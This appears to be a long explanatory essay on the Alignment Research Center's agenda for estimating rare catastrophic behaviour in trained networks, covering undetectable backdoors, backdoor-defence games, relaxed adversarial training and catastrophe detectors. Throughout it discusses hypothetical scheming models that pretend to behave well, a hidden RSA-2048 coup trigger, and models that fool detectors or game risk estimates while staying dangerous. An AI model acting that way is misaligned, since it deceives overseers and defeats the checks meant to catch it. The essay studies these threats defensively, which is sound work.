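Matolcsi doubts that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them. But if the search is rewarded for such improvements, it might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model itself never learned. Without that reward, it might stop at "the model behaves well when asked to" and never discover that the model is pretending.

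When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to design a scoring rule that would make the search find explanations of the important things first, but nobody knew how to write one. One idea was to start from a catastrophe detector and work backwards to the parts of the model that affect the detector's output, but ARC had no method for that either.

A commenter on his post pointed out that ordinary training solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule. Training reduces the loss, and the model ends up doing some of each. The commenter suggested that a good scoring rule for explanations could work the same way. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because training settles these questions in whatever way helps the model perform, and the result may be a schemer. A search for explanations has to uncover the scheming even when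 this doesn't simplify the account of the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that also make no difference to performance.

Training also begins long before anyone knows what they will want to ask. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and only later train it to act as an assistant. E would have to start by explaining why the model predicts text well, in enough detail to answer later questions such as whether the model will protect a diamond. Matolcsi finds this "very daunting".

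ARC changed its position in 2026. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote, replying to Matolcsi, that the group no longer plans to choose what to explain. Instead, the advice should capture everything the network has learned, in about as many parameters as the network has. The estimator becomes a family G_m, where m is the amount of computation it may use. The advice leaves out details with no structure behind them, and G_m works out more of these as m grows. For example, the drop in a chess program's win rate after it loses its queen should no longer count as inexplicable. ARC expects to deduce the drop from the program and its opponent, more accurately than by playing a comparable number of games.

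This removes the need for a scoring rule that puts the important things first, at least when the whole system is a computation that researchers can write down. But it requires a complete explanation, which ARC can't yet give for its 432-weight network. The reply concedes that the change makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps, but presents this as an advantage because failure would come sooner and be harder to excuse. Matolcsi answered that he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge.

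In his original post, he wrote that he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic models. A method that explained only networks that find the second-largest number would impress him less.

### Advice that nobody can verify

G cannot reject false advice the way a proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and ARC has decided that it doesn't need to.

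For example, suppose a function gives a random 0 or 1 on each of 10,000 possible inputs. Its average is typically within about 0.005 of 0.5. Now suppose the training algorithm tries a million such functions and keeps the one with the highest average, which will be around 0.524. The chosen function has no structure that explains its high average. If G runs it on 1,000 inputs and assumes that half of the rest give 1, its estimate will be about 0.502, which is 0.022 too low. Estimating the average from 1,000 random samples is typically off by only 0.016.

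E can fix this because it had access to the search. It includes in the advice that the function is the highest of a million, and G raises its estimate for the unchecked inputs to about 0.524. But G can't check that claim without repeating the search or running the function on most of its inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates that, with verifiable advice, G would have to run |θ| times as long to match sampling, where |θ| is the size of the network's parameters. This factor comes from the way random functions vary. With N possible inputs, a random function's average typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/(2√N). Parameters of |θ| bits can specify any of 2^|θ| functions, and the one whose average is furthest from 0.5 differs by roughly √|θ| times as much. The squared error of guessing 0.5 is therefore about |θ| times larger for that function. To make up for this without trusting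 the advice, G needs time for about |θ|/ε² runs of the network instead of 1/ε². For a network with a billion parameters, the estimate would take about a billion times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

ARC defends unverifiable advice by arguing that a solution to the train-and-explain problem would include a proof that E's advice gives accurate estimates on average over training runs. Nobody would then need to check the advice from each run. This is reasonable if there is a proof, but ARC's theorem for wide networks covers only random weights. Without a proof, researchers would have to test an E that seemed to work by comparing its estimates with results from sampling, which is possible only for events common enough to appear in the samples.

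Even that comparison takes some care. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matches their sampled figure to all six decimal places. The code is private, and the perfect match is a reason for doubt, because even ten billion random samples would leave an uncertainty of about 0.000002. The two figures may well come from the same set of inputs.

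### Triggers that nobody can find

An explanation could leave out a hidden trigger and still agree perfectly with sampling. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide such a trigger using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker can add a signature check to any model, so that it misbehaves when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor, however often they run the model.

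Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check. But the team showed how to hide a backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. Their method works for certain networks with random early weights, where training adjusts only the later ones. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The networks with one wide hidden layer that ARC has made progress on also have a random first layer. ARC's accuracy target for these networks is an average over honest random draws, so meeting it would guarantee nothing if someone had tampered with the draws.

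These results concern static detection, where the defender sees no trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied dynamic detection, where the trigger has arrived. They defined the task as a game for a given class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
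2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to tell which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw examples from D.

The trigger has to be random. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that returns 1 only on x*, and then an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f with a random input or f* with x*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one input, along with a second, unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this, but it also means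 that the theorems don't apply to an attacker who can choose the trigger.

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is

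max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if the backdoor affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender can win by predicting what the original function would have answered. The defender runs the function on a random sample, uses the results to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With 100,000 examples, a suitable learning algorithm predicts wrongly at most 1% of the time. There is also about a 10% chance that the sample includes an input on which the backdoor changed the answer, which could make the prediction wrong. Repeating the process with new samples and taking a majority vote almost eliminates this risk, so the defender loses at most a few percent of the time.

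Real defenders have limited time, so they need an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. But they also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, which can represent almost anything a computer does quickly.

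The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient method can tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker combines this with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and changes the function's answer on x*. The scrambled code then gives the defender no usable sign that the answer is wrong. Most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible.

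Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input's bits and gives the answer at the "leaf" where the tests end. When all inputs are equally likely, the paper gives a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. One such defence flags inputs that end at a very deep leaf. A leaf that takes k tests to reach receives only 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. If the trees have up to 1,000 leaves, ε is 10⁻¹², and the defender flags any input that takes 20 or more tests, a random input triggers a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time.

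This also catches nearly every trigger. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as x*. If both leaves took fewer than 20 questions to reach, the trees would disagree on at least 2⁻³⁸ of inputs, which is more than ε allows. So at least one of the leaves must take 20 or more questions to reach. The leaf in the original tree rarely does, because the attacker chose that tree before x* was picked at random. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it. The defender needs to know how the tree reached its answer, but not what the correct answer is. Neural networks, however, have no equally simple measure of how unusual a calculation is.

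### Why ARC wants to watch training

If someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, but an explaining algorithm E that had tracked training from the start might still succeed. Suppose a training algorithm writes a readable program with a backdoor, then scrambles it and stores the result as weights. An inspector given only the weights can't recover the backdoor, but E has access to the program before it is scrambled. Winer thinks E could probably record everything a model learns during training, although cryptography suggests that no one could extract it all afterwards. ARC therefore believes that reliable detection has to include monitoring training.

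This would rule out some models, such as an old model that a developer trains further but whose earlier training nobody monitored. Matolcsi thought in 2025 that such a case could make ARC's plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the developer to retrain the model from scratch.

The scrambled program example also makes E's job look easier than it probably is. Ordinary training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights, without first writing a readable program, and the structure may be no easier to recognise halfway through than at the end. But the theorem shows only that some circuits are impossible to defend, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them.

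*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some support for this more hopeful view. Kaneko considers attackers who can only mislabel training examples. For such a backdoor to work, the model has to learn from the labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The attacks of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues avoid this limit by tampering with random numbers or adding code to the model.

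Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the key made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. This suggests that training on data alone can't easily hide a trigger behind cryptography. But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the developers of a deceptive model may have no such examples until it misbehaves.

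### How likely is ARC to succeed?

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he described the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely". The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

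He bases his case for the search on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Training now discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic process could explain them. However, mathematicians choose what to study, and they may prefer patterns that seem likely to have an explanation. Training selects for low loss, whether or not the result is easy to explain.

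One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, which would mean that any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. ARC answered that the two questions aren't really related. The comparison would be fairer if ARC had to find an explanation for any possible set of weights. In the train-and-explain version, E only has to explain networks that an actual training run produced, and it can follow the run.

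Matolcsi puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0%, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He compares ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York. He still thinks that the research could produce a useful technique, and that ARC deserves credit for having a plan at all.

Christiano expects that if ARC's approach is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

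## Could the estimates make a real model safer?

If ARC found a way to estimate a trained model's chance of catastrophe, developers could refuse to release a model with a high estimate. ARC also wants to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, even if nobody ever finds an input on which the model fails.

### Training without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center describes this as two optimisation processes working against each other. M is again the model, C the catastrophe detector and D a distribution over inputs:

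1. An attacker, which can be a program, adjusts D to make E[C(M(x))] as high as possible.
2. At the same time, the developers adjust M to make it as low as possible.

In ordinary adversarial training, D contains a single input, so the expected value is 1 if M fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker therefore makes no progress until it finds a failure, whereas a wider D lets it progress gradually.

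For example, suppose the input is one number x from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and M does something catastrophic whenever x is above 6. If the mean of x is 0, this happens about once in a billion inputs. The attacker can raise the mean to 1, which raises the probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The developers then change the weights so that M fails catastrophically only when x is above 8, and the probability falls to about 10⁻¹². An estimate from 10,000 samples would almost always be zero throughout, so neither side could tell which changes raise or lower the probability. Both sides can tell if they calculate the probability from the bell curve and the weights, even though nobody has seen an x above 6.

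The Alignment Research Center's essay on tail risk proposes the same thing for real networks. The attacker would choose the means and covariances of the inputs, and covariance propagation would supply the estimate. This is an example of "relaxed adversarial training", in which the attacker doesn't have to find an actual input that makes the model fail.

According to Wu and Hilton, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failure probability amounts to adversarial training, because both need inputs on which the model fails. Lowering an activation-extrapolation estimate would be a new way to make failures rarer, but that method was the less accurate of the two in their experiment.

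Latent adversarial training, an existing technique, already does part of what these estimates might do. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that would cause a bad output, then trains the model to behave well despite them, without anyone having to find an input that produces those activations. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling from the model's ordinary activations with random noise added. An estimate based on an explanation would replace the arbitrary noise with a distribution derived from the input distribution D and the model's weights.

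### Inputs that follow no formula

In the example with one number, everyone knew the input distribution. Nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot.

Matolcsi imagines an explanation that shows that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Each property appears in two of 10,000 real prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together with probability (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also care less about the truth. If half of the extremely unkind prompts are extremely untrue, and half of those are also extremely unnecessary, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about six million times higher. The model's weights may not reflect this correlation at all, because it comes from the people who write the prompts.

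Matolcsi reports that ARC thinks nobody can hope to do better. The explanation should include the connection if the weights reflect it, but otherwise the estimator doesn't need information that the model lacks. He finds this reasonable, but it makes him doubt that the estimates could predict ordinary misbehaviour, such as how often a chatbot will turn hostile towards its users, since the model probably has no information about that either.

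He is more hopeful about using the estimates only for training, because D then doesn't have to match the real world. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could already be useful. But constructing D would still be hard. Its samples should look realistic, and the attacker has to guess that the model might misbehave on some input from D without being able to name such an input.

Generative models, which turn random noise into realistic text or pictures, might help. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the generator and the model as one large network whose input is the noise. An estimator could start from the noise because it follows a known formula. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that this only moves the problem to the generator, because somebody has to train it on real data and the estimator then needs an explanation of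 it.

Mike Winer of ARC gives a different reply. No study of a model's weights will show how often people ask for help with homework rather than with relationships, so somebody has to count. He argues that counting is safe in this case. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature to do so. Developers can therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they work out the model's behaviour from its weights. (Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples.)

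In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Developers estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output from the bell curve and the weights. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails when the input is above 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 samples, the developers can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, so their estimate of the failure rate is typically off by about 4%. If they instead counted failures in the same samples, they would usually find none. Even with a threshold of 6, where the failure rate is one in a billion, the typical error is only about 6%.

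This accuracy depends on the inputs following a bell curve all the way out to the threshold. Suppose one input in ten million comes from an unrelated source and is always above 6. The true failure rate is then about 100 times the estimate, and 10,000 samples would almost certainly include nothing from that source. Such errors can arise naturally, without anything having been optimised to mislead developers. Winer accepts that the method needs some assumption about which distributions are likely. He also says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now sees handling such data as a series of well-defined technical questions.

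An explanation of a model also can't cover everything, because some of the model's behaviour depends on facts about the world. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to treat the pairing as an unexplained fact about the training text, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But an explanation that also treated "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as an unexplained fact would not reveal that a model was deceptive.

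In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC proposes looking for the simplest facts about the data from which the model's behaviour follows. A tiny part of a model can store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. That claim could be true of the data if someone had removed every input on which the model misbehaved, but no sensible learning method would select such a complicated hypothesis. This is a plausible way to separate the two cases, though ARC hasn't yet tried it on a network. Another ARC researcher had hoped to postpone the question, but conceded after talking to colleagues that no realistic use in AI safety can avoid it.

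### A trigger nobody can produce

Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody has found its factors. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester can produce them. Computers may be able to find them one day, so the model could still see them later.

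An attacker could put random guesses at the factors into D, but each guess would have a chance of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being right, because each factor probably has about 309 digits. A perfectly accurate estimator would return a number about that small. Training on it would achieve nothing, because errors elsewhere in the estimate would be vastly larger. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher at ARC lists this among the three objections that worry them most.

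The Alignment Research Center says D must therefore be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, "inputs that contain two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" is a clear description, even though nobody can produce such an input. An estimator might detect from the weights that the model multiplies two numbers and misbehaves if the result is RSA-2048. The model would misbehave on every input that fits the description, so the estimate should be high. Training could then remove the behaviour before anyone had factorised the number.

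Nobody has an estimator that can do this, and the attacker would still have to think of this particular puzzle. ARC hopes to cover events that only the model can predict by including in the estimate whatever the model knows about its future inputs, but Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution. He notes that mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't have this problem.

### A detector that a model can fool

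The plan so far assumes that C can recognise a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center suggests building C from several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. This method can make even a vague property into a precise function. For example, Wu and Hilton would define "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 ending its answer with YES when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs.

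However, a careful detector is harder to analyse. *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a comment on ARC's tail-risk essay, considers the case where the detector, C, is a single run of a weaker model. Developers could then run C on every output, which would solve most of the problems that tail-risk estimates address. If C is a long investigation by many copies of a model, developers can't run it every time, so estimates would be more useful, but the estimator would have to handle the whole investigation rather than one network.

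In the vault story, the Alignment Research Center points out that even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion. Training the system to lower the probability of detectable tampering might get it to protect the sensors, even if developers have no example of sophisticated tampering. This is optimistic, because training could also lower that probability by making the tampering harder to detect.

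False alarms can also spoil the estimate. Suppose a harmless model sets off C by accident on one input in a billion, and a deceptive model does the same but also attempts a real catastrophe on one input in a trillion. Their estimates would differ by only 0.1%. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

A model much cleverer than C might find harmful actions that C never recognises. ARC's answer is to add an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 if C returns 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would first make C good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then find an explanation of why C normally returns 0, use it to build A, and train M to lower

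E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}], with x drawn from D,

while the attacker adjusts D to raise it. M is then penalised if either detector returns 1:

| M's action | C | A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Openly catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophic, but disguised to fool C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest but new | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last row depends on whether A distinguishes harmless new behaviour from harmful new behaviour. If it doesn't, training will discourage a new way of defending the diamond as strongly as a disguised theft. ARC's remedy for a weak detector therefore relies on mechanistic anomaly detection, for which ARC has no general algorithm.

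### Errors that training could exploit

Training a model to lower an estimate can make the estimate less accurate, because training favours any change that lowers the estimate, whether or not it makes the model safer. Matolcsi expects this to be dangerous unless the estimates are very reliable.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of an error that training could exploit. Let h be a function that turns its input into a 0 or 1 that looks random. A network calculates h(x) and passes it on with x. It then calculates h(x) a second time and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. If h is complicated enough, an estimator that models one layer at a time will treat the two results as independent coin tosses and estimate a 0.5 probability that they match.

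Suppose a network makes 40 such checks, each with a different function, and acts catastrophically only if all of them match. The estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, even though the network acts catastrophically every time. Sampling would expose this network immediately, unless the checks ran only after some rare condition was met. A model could therefore get a lower estimate by adding checks while remaining just as dangerous. Nobody knows whether ordinary training would ever produce such checks.

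ARC hopes that an estimator could model all the layers together and detect that both steps calculate the same thing. But if the estimator's model of the activations includes combinations that no input can produce, a network can distort the estimate by checking whether its own activations are consistent. The check always passes, but the estimator will assign some probability to its failing. If the model includes only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate can be above zero only if at least one of those inputs fails. The estimator would then have to search for failing inputs, which ARC wanted to avoid. ARC's tentative solution is to use summary statistics, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution have exactly those values.

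Winer would rely on watching training to keep an estimator accurate even when a model is optimised against it. The estimator's advice would then include whatever the model learns. In his example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the model's plan used them, the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise, even though no human knew about the effect.

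*Returning to ARC* describes a similar danger in current training, where penalties for bad behaviour may teach a model to try harder to avoid the penalties. Researchers could test on a small scale whether training against an estimate does any better. They could plant a rare trigger for misbehaviour in a model, train the model to lower its estimated risk without showing it the trigger, and then enter the trigger. The estimate was a useful guide if the misbehaviour has gone, but if only the estimate has fallen, training has exploited an error in the estimate. Mechanistic distillation trained a network on an estimate, but the network had no rare failure to remove.

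### Knowing as much as the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect accurate estimates for every possible network, since that would require solving problems that are almost certainly intractable. It aims for estimates that use all the information that went into producing the model, which it illustrates with a logic puzzle.

Suppose a model acts catastrophically if its input, read as a list of true-or-false values, satisfies a formula with 100 clauses. Each clause has the form "A or B or C", so a random input satisfies it seven times out of eight. If someone picked the formula at random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, is a sensible estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour, even though the true probability for that formula may be zero. Now suppose training favoured formulas that are easy to satisfy, and produced one in which setting a single variable to true satisfies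 20 clauses. The probability is then about seven times higher. An estimator that treats the formula as random would give too low an estimate, but a program that followed the training could have recorded why it produced that formula.

ARC often describes this standard as knowing the probability "as well as the model does". Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what this means and says he still can't explain it. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

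ARC usually responds that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own, even if that isn't precise. Matolcsi considers two things this could mean. The model's "knowledge" could be probabilities that training made implicit in the weights, but he can't say what those would be for the ChatGPT question. Alternatively, a scheming model might estimate how likely its signal for a coup is to appear, and use that number in its plans. Extracting the number would be very useful, but this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. The number would be in the model's activations while it was planning, and following a distribution of inputs through the layers wouldn't help find it.

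In its 2026 reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC makes the standard more definite, at least for facts about the outside world. Developers would train a separate set of representations to predict whatever in the environment affects the model's loss, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers. The model learns by lowering that loss, so ARC argues that these representations should capture at least everything the model could have learned. ARC says it could test this fairly quickly, but only after it can explain networks whose environment is purely computational.
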